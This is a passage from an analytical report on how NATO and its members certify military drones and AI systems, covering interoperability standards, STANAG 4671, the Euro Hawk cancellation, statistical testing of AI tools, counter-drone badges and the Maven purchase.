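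If ten countries' systems each have their own format and every system must exchange data with every other, engineers need 90 one-way converters. With a common format they need only 20, one for sending and one for receiving in each country. Standards have been attractive partly because converters were expensive. AI can now write software cheaply, which is a good economic argument for translating between formats instead. But the converters still need testing, and when one country updates its system, 18 of the 90 may stop working, compared with 2 of the 20.

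Translation therefore seems most useful for old equipment that members will not replace soon. For new equipment, the Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* (2026) recommends that NATO instead require interoperability standards in all new purchases of surveillance systems by 2029. Common standards also worked well in Latvia in August, two months before FUSE. Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems* reports that engineers at the Baltic Trust exercise connected counter-drone equipment through SAPIENT, which had linked more than 70 systems in earlier trials.

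Translation also does not settle who may see what. A translator has to read a message to convert it, so both countries must trust it with their secrets. Vandier accepted this, saying that NATO already had the technology but could not share classified data on a large scale. He suggested that AI could also pick out what an ally needs and mask the rest. Unlike the guards in Afghanistan, a language model can read a Word file, but someone still has to decide what it should hide and accept the risk that it misses something. Major General Rainer Beeck, NATO's cyberspace commander, told a conference in November that "the problem is the trust", according to The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare*.

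The risk of error depends on how NATO uses the AI. If a model writes a converter once, engineers can test the converter and use it unchanged until one of the systems changes. A model that translates each message as it arrives may handle formats that nobody has prepared for, but it can also make a new mistake at any time. Officials do not appear to have said publicly which method they tried.

Two countries' systems can differ without either being wrong. Suppose one country's air defence system sorts aircraft into friendly, hostile and unknown, and another's has a fourth category, suspect. A translator that passes data on a suspect aircraft to the first system has to label it either hostile or unknown, and the label could determine whether a battery fires. Governments that write a standard have to agree on the label beforehand, while those that rely on a translator may find out which label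 it used only after a battery has fired.

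## Airworthiness certification of military drones

Drones generally may not fly over towns or among airliners unless they are certified as safe. Aviation authorities are stricter about this than a commander in a crisis would be about mission networks, since the commander would probably let a badly connected corps join. In 2013 Germany gave up its planned fleet of Euro Hawk surveillance drones, largely because certifying them had become too difficult and expensive. In 2019 Italy certified a NATO drone from the same family.

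### Who certifies a military drone

A type certificate is a formal finding that an aircraft's design meets a set of safety requirements. It applies to one configuration, so an owner who wants to change the design has to go back to the authority that certified it. The accompanying documents list the approved manuals and any exemptions.

Military airworthiness authorities are national. Zimmer's *Musterzulassung von militärischen Luftfahrzeugen in Deutschland* explains that civil aviation law in the European Union excludes aircraft on military duty, though governments must take its safety aims into account. Britain has its Military Aviation Authority, and Italy has a directorate in its defence ministry. NATO has no such authority, so the drones it owns need a certificate from a member country.

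NATO tried to make the national certificates comparable. In September 2007 it announced that a working group had spent about 18 months on common rules for fixed-wing drones weighing between 150 and 20,000 kg. NATO expected the rules to make it easier for one country's drones to gain access to another's airspace.

### What STANAG 4671 requires

The rules became NATO's *STANAG 4671*. The drafters started from the European civil code for small aeroplanes and kept its numbering, so the sections on structure, engine and equipment follow the civil ones closely. They added one section on the radio link that carries commands and another on the ground control station, neither of which a crewed aeroplane has. Many requirements are concrete. For example, a fireproof part must withstand a flame of about 1,100 °C for 15 minutes without creating a hazard.

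Designers also have to work out how each function could fail and how bad the result would be. A failure is catastrophic if it could lead to an uncontrolled crash that kills somebody. The standard expresses likelihood per flight hour, and "extremely remote" means between one in 100,000 and one in a million. If a country flew five drones for 2,000 hours each a year, a failure at the upper end of that range would happen about once in ten years, and one at the lower end about once in a century.

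A member that ratifies STANAG 4671 agrees to adopt these requirements in its own certification rules, though it may enter reservations. If its authority then finds that a drone complies, the drone "should have streamlined approval" to fly in other countries that have ratified. This provision covers only airworthiness. The standard leaves out how a drone avoids other aircraft, which frequencies it may use, and how well its command link resists interference, so a neighbour could accept the certificate and still refuse entry for any of these reasons.

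### Euro Hawk

Germany wanted Euro Hawk to replace its Breguet Atlantic aircraft, which intercepted radio and radar signals until the last one retired in 2010. The government signed the contract in January 2007, eight months before NATO announced its common rules. The contract was worth $559 million, according to AIN's *Germany Cancels Further Euro Hawk Procurement* (2013). Northrop Grumman and the European firm EADS had founded the contractor, Euro Hawk GmbH, for the project. The company was to install a German sensor package in the Global Hawk, an existing American drone. Germany would get one demonstrator and, later, four production aircraft.

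The German certifiers needed evidence about an already finished design, and that evidence was in the United States. FDP's *Euro Hawk*, an account of the inquiry by a party then in government, states that the American partners either could not produce the necessary documents or were not allowed to send them, so Germany would have had to recreate them at great expense. The German government confirmed the core of this in Bundestag's *Weitere Verwendung der HALE-Drohne Euro Hawk* (2014), a written answer to parliament, which states that the legal dispute was about whether the American certification papers were good and complete enough for a German type certificate. American export controls were so strict that the ministry needed a one-time permit from the US State Department to show project documents to its own parliament and auditors.

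Officials knew about the problem for years. According to the FDP, they postponed type certification in 2010. The auditor Angelika Bauch told the parliamentary inquiry that the ministry should have reassessed the programme in 2011 and that "project controls did not work", as Shephard Media's *Inquiry investigates Euro Hawk failures* reports. As late as December 2012, a German delegation told a conference in Montreal that the project was mature enough for conditional entry into European airspace, according to DW's *Botched project* (2013).

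Defence Minister Thomas de Maizière stopped the Euro Hawk project in May 2013. A question to the government from Green members of parliament, *Konsequenzen aus dem Rüstungsprojekt „Euro Hawk“* (Keul, Brugger and colleagues, 2014), put spending by then at up to EUR 668 million. It attributed the decision to problems with approval for civil airspace and unforeseeable cost risks. Germany also had no replacement for the Breguet Atlantic, and 31 soldiers had finished their training for a drone that would not enter service.

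The manufacturers answered in a statement from EuroHawk GmbH that the system had flown "flawlessly and safely" throughout its tests. This may well be true, but a single demonstrator cannot fly enough hours to prove that a fatal failure is a one-in-a-million event, so certifiers depend on design records and analysis.

The certification rules only partly explain the cancellation. The minister, not a certifying authority, ended the project, and the auditor blamed poor management. Stricter managers might have settled the documentation question before signing the contract, or stopped the project in 2010 at a lower cost. But under the rules, the ministry had to pay to make up for the missing paperwork if it wanted the fleet.

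Germany did not recover the money in court. Its lawyers advised against suing because the state would have had to prove its case, might have shared the blame, and could have claimed only against Euro Hawk GmbH's assets, not those of its two parent companies. Keul and colleagues asked whether future contracts would oblige suppliers to produce the certification documents and carry out any extra tests at their own expense. A buyer of the vehicle-finding tool would need a similar clause for training data and test records, since a software firm may be just as reluctant to hand them over.

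### The same family in Italy

NATO was meanwhile buying five Global Hawks of another version, the RQ-4D, for ground surveillance from the air base at Sigonella, Italy. Germany's certification problem became a threat to this alliance programme a few days after the Euro Hawk decision, when two FDP politicians demanded that Germany withhold further money until the allies had settled how to certify the drones. FDP's *Drei Bundesregierungen bei Euro Hawk beteiligt* (2013) put the cost of the NATO programme at about EUR 3 billion, of which Germany's share was about EUR 400 million.

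Italy, as the host, handled the certification. Its directorate issued the military type certificate, which a NATO official received at a ceremony in Rome in October 2019, according to The Aviationist's *NATO's RQ-4D Global Hawk Remotely Piloted Aircraft Gets Military Type Certification* (2019). NATO then had to check that the complete system met its requirements. The force became ready for its first operations in February 2021, according to ExecutiveBiz's *NATO's Alliance Ground Surveillance Force Gains Mission Ready Status* (2021).

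Neither government appears to have explained publicly why Italy could certify its version when Germany could not. One difference is that the rules the Italian Ministry of Defence (2018) wrote for the RQ-4D give a recognised company the design data and require it to investigate every fault and return the aircraft to the state described in its certificate. Germany never gained that much access to the American records. The Italian programme also had several more years, and the certifiers may have set different requirements. A NATO speaker at the ceremony described the route to the certificate as "innovative", which suggests it was unusual.

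### Protector, and whose certificate counts

Britain's Military Aviation Authority certified the Royal Air Force's Protector drone on 29 April 2025, allowing it to fly without geographic restrictions, including over populated areas (European Security & Defence, *RAF Protector RG Mk1 gets MTC*, 2025). On 12 May it landed for the first time at a British airfield other than its home base, which it might need to do in an emergency (Shephard Media, *UK RAF's Protector programme hits new milestones, more aircraft expected this year*).

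Unlike the makers of Euro Hawk, General Atomics designed Protector for certification from the start. It began development in 2014 and built the drone to meet the second edition of STANAG 4671, according to Airframer. This meant giving it lightning and fire protection, anti-icing equipment and a fatigue-resistant structure, and writing its flight-critical software to the standard used for civil airliners. The drone received its certificate 11 years after development began, though that period includes designing the aircraft. No separate certification cost seems to be public for Protector or the RQ-4D.

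Three drones have been described as firsts in military airworthiness certification. Northrop Grumman described the RQ-4D's certificate as the first military type certification of a large uncrewed aircraft (*NATO Alliance Ground Surveillance Aircraft Completes Success*, 2019). The head of the German military aviation authority called the Heron TP, an Israeli drone that Germany uses, probably the first in the world to comply fully with an internationally agreed airworthiness code (EDR Magazine, *German Heron TP (GHTP) awarded the Type Certificate*). When the UK certified the Protector, General Atomics claimed to be the first manufacturer of large drones to earn a certificate on the basis of rigorous standards (*UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, 2025). All three claims could be partly right, because the authorities worked at different times and probably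 with different editions of the standards and different exemptions. The competing claims suggest that certificates from different countries are not easy to compare.

Mutual recognition is the least proven part of the system. Each of the three drones got its certificate from the country that operates or hosts it, and there seems to be no public record of another member accepting one of these certificates without further checks. In 2014 Keul and colleagues asked whether NATO's drones, once certified, could also fly in German airspace, a reasonable question even though Germany was helping to pay for them.

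Australia, which is outside NATO, has published the most detailed account of how far a careful authority relies on STANAG 4671. *Certified Category UAS*, from the country's military airworthiness regulator, DASA, accepts the third edition of the standard as a basis for certification, but only with a long list of additional requirements. The regulator noted that, as of about 2021, designers and authorities had made little use of the standard, so it lacked a proven safety record. It also noted that NATO's own authorities had accepted the standard "with some reservations".

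### Why the certificate had force

An air force cannot routinely fly a large drone over its own country without a type certificate, whereas a NATO member that ignores a STANAG suffers no immediate loss. National aviation rules, not NATO, impose the ban on routine uncertified flights. STANAG 4671 only supplies common content for those rules.

Governments have their own reasons to keep such a ban. The Australian regulator bases its approach on the risk of mid-air collisions and injuries to people on the ground, who in peacetime are mostly the state's own citizens. A minister who waived the rules would have to answer to them for a crash. The vehicle-finding tool would put different people at risk, mainly foreign civilians near a battlefield, who cannot vote the minister out. No law comparable to the airspace rules stops an army from using the tool untested.

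The ban has exceptions. Germany's demonstrator made its test flights under a provisional permit, and in 2014 the government was considering a new permit to test the sensors again. A drone can also fly in airspace that the authorities have closed to other aircraft. Certification therefore matters most to a state that wants to fly drones often over inhabited areas, and much less to one that plans to use them only in a war zone.

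The certifiers' independence also matters. At the time of the Euro Hawk affair, some German certifiers worked in the agency that bought the armed forces' equipment, and others worked in the air force. The government decided to bring them together in a separate military aviation office in Cologne by the end of 2017. Its stated aim was to speed up certification, but the move also took certifiers out of the purchasing agency.

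### A drone standard without a ban

STANAG 4586, the NATO standard for drone control systems, has no such rule behind it. Members began the formal ratification process in 2002, according to NATO. The standard was meant to let one country's ground station work with another country's drone. Defense Update's *STANAG 4586* lists five levels of cooperation. At the first level, a unit receives a drone's data indirectly, and at the second, directly. At the third, it can also control the camera or other payload. The fourth adds control of the drone in flight, and the fifth adds launch and recovery.

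Manufacturers adopted NATO's interface standard. In February 2007, Boeing and the drone maker Insitu showed in a three-hour simulated mission that their ScanEagle system complied, using a software module that connects the drone to the standard interface (Aviation Today's *Boeing UAV Achieves NATO Compliance* (2007)). NATO issued new editions in 2012 and 2017, but it gives details of ratification and implementation only on request or through its standardization websites, and there appears to be no public count of the armies that use the standard. ScanEagle's compliance is evidence that firms saw a market, but it doesn't show that allies fly each other's drones.

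Compliance with the standard "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability", according to the text on EverySpec, because the standard does not cover how well operators are trained or how allies would share a drone in practice. An air force that ignores it can still fly wherever its certificate allows, as long as it has its own ground station. It is at a disadvantage only if it wants to hand its drones over to an ally, which many commanders would be reluctant to do.

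NATO has written a newer standard, STANAG 4817, with common interfaces for controlling uncrewed systems in the air, on land and at sea. Brett Steadman, who chairs the team that supports it, told Janes that it makes integration more flexible and systems easier to interchange. STANAG 4817 does not seem to include a ban either.

### What a certified drone may still do

STANAG 4671 covers the payload only as far as it could endanger the aircraft. If the buyer installed the vehicle-finding tool in a Protector, certifiers would need to know whether it could overheat or interfere with the flight controls, but not how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank.

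The standard also excludes the carriage and release of weapons. A drone can have a special military mode, such as arming and releasing a weapon, that falls below the required level of safety. The drone can still get a type certificate if its designers keep that mode sufficiently separate from the rest of the system while the mode is switched off.

The Australian regulator goes somewhat further. For drones that carry weapons, it wants designers to consider extra interlocks against accidental release, and a safe state for the weapon when the radio link fails. Because poor targeting endangers the public near the target, it also requires designers to consider the effects of delayed or corrupted data and of unreliable satellite navigation. These rules address whether a weapon lands where the operator aimed it. An airworthiness authority does not decide whether the target was lawful.

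The standard was also not written for most of the small drones that change so quickly in Ukraine, which weigh far less than its 150 kg minimum. Authorities may still apply parts of it to them.

### Software that learns

STANAG 4671 does not cover flight in which the drone's actions are "not predictable to the UAV crew", and Australia's regulator lists the same exclusion for the third edition. The standard's definition of "autonomous" refers to predefined processes that run without a command from the crew, so even an autonomous drone is expected to do what its designers planned.

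A tester can trace each line of code in conventional flight software back to a detailed requirement. This is not possible with software that learns from data, so the certifier has to examine the data and the training as well as the finished program.

The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) set out how programme offices were expected to adapt their certification requirements for AI in safety-critical functions. Britain issued a first notice in February 2024, covering AI in safety-critical systems that directly influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. In October 2025 it replaced that notice with the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), which extends to safety-related systems with any influence on those functions, including in drones too small to need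 a certificate.

The British authority does not ban learned software, but its advice is cautious:

- Early applications should use models that stay fixed after training, within a defined set of operating conditions.
- Designers should limit how much depends on the AI, for instance by adding a conventional safety monitor that keeps the whole system within bounds.
- Systems that keep adapting in flight would bring "significant certification challenges" if they affect safety.
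- Testing cannot cover all foreseeable conditions, so applicants should assume that the software may behave abnormally and prepare for it.

An applicant for a certificate has to agree its approach with the authority case by case. The authority explained that it could not yet prescribe a general solution.

A civil standard may eventually supply part of the basis for certifying military drones that use AI. Two industry bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been writing a process for certifying aircraft products that contain AI. Its first version covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples, according to The Air Current. A frozen model is easier to certify because it does not change after testing, but each retraining would require new evidence of safety.

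In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (2025), three Airbus engineers, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, tried out the draft process on invented military examples. One example is a network that helps a tanker aircraft find the plane it is about to refuel. They specified that the network must handle F-15 and F-16 fighters, clear and cloudy skies, and flight over sea and desert, then turned these conditions into rules for the data. Each of four kinds of light had to account for a quarter of the images, and 10% of the images had to contain no aircraft. Real images did not cover all the conditions, so the engineers planned to add synthetic ones.

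In this example, the engineers gave the network a limited role in the refuelling system, so a wrong answer could have only minor consequences for safety. They therefore had to meet only the second-lowest of five levels of software assurance. A network that steered the drone would face much stricter demands. Testing alone could hardly meet them, since it would take about three million flight hours without a failure to be 95% sure that the failure rate was below one per million hours.

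The same method would suit the vehicle-finding tool, with some changes. Most drone footage shows no military vehicles, so test data with only 10% empty images would be of little use for measuring how often the tool raises a false alarm. De Cacqueray and colleagues used automatic target recognition as their second example, and warned that civil AI rules may not be enough for military use. In their view, future standards may also have to cover performance in combat and ethical questions.

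For drones without a type certificate, the British authority adjusts its scrutiny to the risk to life. A small drone flying over an empty training range can therefore carry learned software with fairly light checks, but the authority would want more evidence before allowing the same drone to fly over a town. Where it cannot get enough evidence about adaptive software, it suggests manual overrides and "kill" switches.

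## NATO's planned certificate for responsible AI

An independent authority has to check the design of a large drone before an air force can routinely fly it over its own towns, but no such authority checks the vehicle-finding tool before an army uses it. In 2023 NATO set out to fill part of this gap with a certificate for AI that follows its six principles. It planned to finish the underlying standard that year, but by December 2026 it had not announced one.

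### A standard due in 2023

NATO (2022) published the founding terms of its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) on 13 October 2022. Each NATO country nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board's main task is to turn the principles into toolkits and a certification standard that project teams can use.

Under these terms, NATO expects more of its own staff than of its members. People who run AI projects in NATO's agencies and commands are supposed to assess their own adherence to the principles periodically and to comply with the certification standard once it exists. For members, using the toolkits is optional. NATO also instructed the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, so anyone who thinks a test takes too long can cite that instruction to oppose it.

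The board met on 7 February 2023 to start work on the standard. NATO (2023) promised concrete checks, notably for governability, traceability and reliability, that both companies and public bodies could apply. Lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists took part. The work was due to finish by the end of 2023.

NATO does not appear to have announced any result that year. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides from May 2024 by an adviser at headquarters, still described the board's role as translating the principles into standards, assessments and toolkits. Nguyen also warned that AI was developing faster than the rules for it. Two months later, in its revised AI strategy, NATO still only promised to recommend best practices in testing and certification, which suggests that it had not finished a standard. The published summary of the strategy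 does not mention the board.

The closest later publication is a Data Quality Framework, whose public version NATO approved in August 2025. It gives guidance on data quality, which matters for AI, but does not provide a way to certify a system, and it may not be the board's work.

As of December 2026, NATO does not seem to have published the certification standard, a toolkit or an assessment template, and no ally has publicly reported using any of them. NATO also does not seem to have begun certifying the people who use AI. Some of this material may circulate inside NATO, since its staff were the first intended users, but a company could not apply for a certificate for its vehicle-finding tool.

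### How many tests reliability takes

The founding terms describe a process standard, which would specify how to build and check a system rather than what score it must reach. Developers would still have to decide how many tests are enough, and for reliability that number can be calculated.

Suppose the buyer most fears that the tool will flag a column of refugees as a military convoy. Testers run the tool on *n* independent pieces of footage of such columns, and it never makes this mistake. The failure rate may still be above zero, because a tool that fails once in a thousand cases will usually pass ten tests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually treat a failure rate as ruled out when this chance falls below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of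 0.05 is about −3.

After 30 trials without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. With 300, they can bring that limit down to 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails.

The trials also have to be independent. At 25 frames a second, 3,000 frames are two minutes of video, and if they all show the same refugees on the same road, they count as closer to one trial. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is also not strict for software used at scale. Ukraine's systems analyse more than 100,000 drone feeds a month, so one serious error per 1,000 feeds would mean more than 100 a month.

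Testers can run software on recorded footage overnight, but they have to fly a weapon to test it. At a demonstration on a NATO test range in Latvia in May 2026, a Swedish interceptor drone hit its target, missed, and hit again, according to Defense News' *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (2026). Two hits in three attempts are statistically compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Firing 3,000 interceptors to narrow that range is impractical, so a certifier would have to add simulation and engineering analysis, much as aircraft certifiers do.

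### Why the result expires

The limit of 3/*n* applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the 3,000 clips all came from Latvian forest, testers cannot be certain from them how the tool performs in desert. Suppose it fails in 1 of 1,000 forest cases but 1 of 20 desert cases, and a tenth of its work is in desert. Its overall failure rate is then about 6 in 1,000, six times the limit the testers thought they had shown, even though they ran the test correctly.

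*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that current certification procedures come from conventional weapons and offer little clarity on how to measure AI. One risk it describes is brittleness, a rapid drop in performance outside the training data, sometimes because of changes that a person would consider irrelevant. For example, a model that learned to recognise targets in forest may misidentify vehicles in desert. According to the paper, training on more varied footage does not fully solve this. A system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may still do badly in East Asia, because developers keep adjusting it until it does well in the European tests. These scenarios are illustrations drawn from earlier research, not new measurements.

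A test result also stops being reliable after an update, because retraining can change which mistakes the software makes. Rerunning the same 3,000 clips is easy, but if the developers have used those clips to correct the tool, it may pass only because it has learned them. The testers therefore need new footage each time. If a company retrained its tool every six weeks, they would need about 26,000 new clips a year, each with a label that somebody has checked.

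Ukraine has more of this material than any ally. Its Avengers Labs platform, where firms train and test models, has taken on Britain and Denmark as its first foreign partners, according to Інше ТВ's *Україна представила свій бойовий технологічний досвід на NATO Edge 26* (2026). For a certificate, the platform's operators would have to withhold some of the 5 million frames from developers and group frames from the same flight together. The result would still be weaker evidence about places other than Ukraine.

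A certifier could accept less than this. If an update changed only how the tool displays its results, a short repeat of the old test might be enough. The certifier could also limit the certificate to certain terrain and seasons, and require the unit to report errors in the field. But the buyer would have to read those limits and follow them in wartime.

### Principles without a failure rate

A certifier cannot test accountability with anything like the 3,000 trials. It can check that the buyer has named an officer who is responsible for strikes based on the tool's flags and has the authority to withdraw the tool. Whether that officer is actually held responsible depends on the member country's courts and commanders, and becomes clear only after a mistake. Lawfulness also depends on how a unit uses the tool.

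The other principles fall in between. A certifier can measure governability in a drill by timing how long a crew takes to notice a fault and switch the tool off. It could test explainability by giving analysts a set of wrong flags and checking whether the software's explanations help them catch more of the errors. It can measure bias as a difference in error rates between groups or regions, but to show fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 in each of ten regions, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure instead of 3,000.

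The board had good reason to choose a process standard, which can cover all six principles, whereas a score can cover only some of them. A process standard also holds up better when software is updated, because a company changes its way of working less often than its software. The weakness is that a company could define its use cases, keep perfect records, run 30 tests where it needed 3,000, and still get a certificate. The board could prevent this by requiring more trials where a failure would do more harm, just as aviation authorities set lower limits on failures per flight hour for more harmful failures. Agreeing on those numbers might take longer than drafting the rest of the standard, which may be one reason for the delay, although NATO has not explained it.

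### The plan to adopt faster

NATO still had no certificate when its leaders endorsed the *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) at the summit in The Hague on 25 June 2025. The plan covers new technology in general, including AI. Under it, allies should generally take no more than 24 months to go from identifying a need to having a new product in their forces. Within that period, market research should take about three months, and testing and integration should take no more than 12 months from when a member finds a possible solution.

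That leaves nine months for everything else. Cristian Coman of NCIA said a conventional tender takes nine to twelve months just to reach a signed contract, according to CursDeGuvernare's *NATO lansează o platformă de tip „e-commerce” pentru achizițiile de capacități antidronă*. A member that kept its usual tender would use all of the remaining time or exceed it.

The allies therefore agreed to change how they buy, test, and communicate with industry:

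- Buying. Governments are to describe a problem and let companies propose solutions, instead of writing detailed requirements first. Members that wish to can join a partnership and buy a product that another member's innovation agency has already chosen in a competition, without holding another one.
- Testing. NATO and its members are to open test sites, called Innovation Ranges, and award NATO Innovation Badges to products that have passed through suitable tests. They also "endeavour" to speed up the recognition of one another's certification standards, on a voluntary basis.
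- Communicating. NATO is to tell companies more about what its defence planning requires, and to set up a single point of contact for them.

NATO made members responsible for carrying out the plan, so a member that takes 30 months faces no penalty. It also asked them to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks". The phrase refers to wasted money or irregular contracts, but skipping a test can also put civilians at risk. The leaders wrote that adoption must follow the six principles, but they did not mention the DARB or its certificate.

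By July 2026, NATO had test ranges in operation, had run a first round of trials in the Baltic, and had a pilot catalogue that matches new products to capability targets. It repeated the 24-month goal but published no figure for how long members were taking. At a briefing in Brussels in February, an official told UK Defence Journal that 24 months was reasonable "based on empirical data", and that off-the-shelf products could arrive in six to nine months. Without the data, it is hard to say whether the plan has made any difference.

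According to UK Defence Journal, a NATO official said at a briefing in Latvia in May that industry was easy to work with but that NATO's own institutions, which work to very different timescales, were harder to change.

### What a badge attests

The planned badge was to show how mature a product was and that it had been through tests and security checks. Products could earn it at several kinds of site, including exercises and DIANA's test centres. DIANA has more than 200 test centres across the 32 members, according to EDR Magazine, and chose 150 companies from 24 countries for its 2026 programme (NATO DIANA, 2025). However, NATO has not published a common AI test for all the centres, so a pass in Spain may not mean the same thing as a pass in Canada.

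NATO has developed its badge furthest for counter-drone systems. Officials described it in May 2026 as a score from one to ten for each of several uses, such as protecting a convoy or a stretch of border, according to UK Defence Journal. Testers follow common procedures, which NATO is adapting from a European civil standard for counter-drone equipment. Observers from other ranges attend so that testers in Italy and Latvia apply the same method. NATO counts five pilot ranges, but press reports sometimes give six because Finland and Sweden share one, as the list in The Brussels Times' *NATO starts first testing campaign of drone interception technologies* (2026) shows.

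This would give a buyer better evidence than a sales demonstration. Tests at the Latvian range, at Sēlija, can be demanding. UK Defence Journal's *Latvia drone range pushing NATO industry to meet reality* reports that more than 90% of the electronic warfare products in the first round failed against drones that soldiers had modified for the battlefield. Many firms had designed their jammers for ordinary commercial drones, but the test drones switched frequencies. Some of these firms then stayed away from the second round because they feared for their reputation. Major Modris Kairišs, who runs the centre responsible for the range, replied that companies should come there to improve their products, not to sell them. But a badge is also a selling point, and a firm that expects to fail can avoid the test. Until most products have badges, a buyer cannot tell whether a product without one failed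 the test or never took it.

The badge covers the configuration that the testers saw. Claudio Palestini, NATO's head of innovation and technology adoption, said in Defense News' *NATO to cultivate vetted counter-drone vendor pool* (2026) that companies would be able to retest and earn a new badge whenever they changed a system. He also estimated that drone tactics in Ukraine had evolved every two to three weeks between 2023 and 2025, and said that NATO wanted a test campaign about every six weeks. A system could face two or three changes in tactics before its next chance to be tested. UK Defence Journal's *NATO has a counter-drone problem* warned that a system awarded a badge in September might be quite different by December. In May, NATO and its members were still negotiating which updates would be small enough to leave a badge valid.

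A system's score also depends on where it is tested. The Sēlija range is a cleared square of grass and sand, two kilometres on each side, surrounded by pine forest. During the May demonstrations, even light rain made it harder to see what was happening. A system that scored nine there might score five over a dusty plain, for the same reason that the forest clips could not show how the vehicle-finding tool behaves in desert.

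What officials have described also leaves out most of the six principles. One interceptor shown at Sēlija, Origin Robotics' Blaze, uses computer vision to close in on its target, and an operator decides whether to detonate the warhead. Tests at a range can measure how often Blaze reaches its target. A reviewer concerned with responsible use would also want to know whether it might chase a rescue helicopter, and whether the operator has enough time and a clear enough picture to decide against detonating. Testers could add these checks, but nothing NATO has published requires them.

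### Sales before badges

NATO expected to award the first badges after the September 2026 test campaign, but it does not appear to have announced any. Its counter-drone marketplace opened anyway on 5 November with 16 systems from five companies, although in May NATO had planned for 18. In July NATO had promised that systems in the marketplace would be "NATO-tested, NATO-compatible".

NCIA chose the five companies from about 80 bids after roughly four months of evaluation. It relied on experience from exercises and national and NATO innovation projects, and all the systems were already in use in allied countries or Ukraine, according to News' *NATO launches counter-drone marketplace to speed up access to defense technologies* (2026). Use in war is valuable evidence, but it is hard to compare because two systems may have faced different drones in different weather. Cazalet notes in *Procurement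 in one day* (2026) that the official announcements did not specify which of the companies' products were on offer.

NATO also set aside EUR 3.1 million so that members and commands can test the systems further, about EUR 190,000 for each. The systems cost between EUR 1.6 million and EUR 25 million. No ally had completed a purchase at the launch, so it is too early to say whether buyers will rely on NATO's evaluation or repeat it.

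### National assurance

NATO members that want to check their AI for responsible use have to rely on their own rules. Britain's are in JSP 936, a defence ministry directive on AI. The boards that run the ministry's main branches must send a senior official an annual statement of "AI Ethical Assurance", with evidence that auditors can check. This description of the rules comes from *Statement of AI Ethics Assurance* (Kennedy-Long, 2026), a supplier's declaration for a military training platform called NOVA. The supplier assessed NOVA against the ministry's five principles and rated its remaining risk as moderate, which calls for board-level oversight. A seller's assessment of its own product is weak evidence about the product, but it is a more useful example of the paperwork on which a board's annual statement might rest, and of how much depends on whether somebody at the ministry checks it.

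The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, offers a toolkit that lets programme managers, developers, lawyers and users assess a system together. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* called it essentially an interactive online checklist, and reported in 2024 that the Pentagon was also preparing a guide for allies. That plan dates from the Biden administration, and the policy changes of 2026 may have superseded it. The standard testing methods that President Trump ordered in June were due in early October.

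The British directive gives senior boards a yearly duty, while the American toolkit applies to single projects. Both rely heavily on people assessing systems that they are building or buying, as do the self-assessments that NATO asks of its own staff. NATO's planned certificate is stricter about who does the testing, because outsiders run the tests, but those tests measure much less.

### Whether allies accept one another's findings

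No ally appears to have publicly accepted another's finding that a military AI system is reliable or responsible. The Rapid Adoption Action Plan does not require them to do so, and even its voluntary clause covers only the recognition of certification standards, so a member could accept Britain's standard and still insist on testing each product itself.

In May 2026 Latvia signed a letter of intent to let the Dutch armed forces use the Sēlija range, according to C4ISRNET's *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (2026). The two countries would share a test site, but the Dutch would still produce their own results. Militarnyi's *Latvia Opens Military AI and 6G Communications Testing Center With U.S. Participation* (2026) reports that a new centre in Latvia for testing military AI and communications, with American participation, may allow similar cooperation.

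The US Army runs its own counter-drone marketplace and aimed to open it to 25 partner nations by the end of summer 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 Marketplace strengthens allies' defense against drone threats*. The Army advertises the marketplace's products as "vetted and proven", and Poland has committed to buying from it. A Polish purchase would show some trust in American vetting, but it might equally reflect price, delivery times or a wish to stay close to Washington. Poland could still run its own tests on what it receives.

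When national law requires each member to issue its own certificate, members can easily end up repeating one another's tests, as they have with artillery. If 32 members each ran 3,000 trials of the vehicle-finding tool, they would run 96,000 in total, possibly all on similar footage of European farmland. If they divided the work instead, Norway could test the tool in snow and Spain on dry plains, and each could publish its results by terrain and software version. A buyer would then need to add trials only for conditions nobody had covered. To trust Norway's result, however, the buyer would want to know what the Norwegian clips showed and how the testers had labelled them, and Norway might not want to reveal what its drones can see.

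## NATO's Maven purchase and the AUKUS trials of shared AI

Allies could avoid much of the work of repeating one another's tests and writing converters between their systems by using the same software. NATO moved in this direction in March 2025, when it bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for the command that runs its operations. Australia, Britain and the United States have tried a narrower approach under AUKUS, in which each country keeps its own equipment and the three exchange the AI models that run on it.

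### What NATO bought

Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and other sources, picks out possible targets and troop movements, and proposes courses of action to commanders, according to RTVI's *НАТО внедрило систему ИИ Palantir для слежения за ВС РФ*, a Russian outlet's summary of a report in The Times. NATO's purchasing agency, NCIA, lists large language models among the system's types of AI. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) says that NATO's operational headquarters, SHAPE, plans to use Maven to bring in new AI models from across the alliance. The vehicle-finding tool could be one of them.

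NATO took six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring Maven, one of its fastest purchases ever. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) reported that the allies agreed to buy from a single source, without a competition. This saved the months a tender takes, but it also means nobody outside NATO can see how a rival would have compared. NATO was buying for its own headquarters, so members did not have to ratify anything or replace their own equipment.

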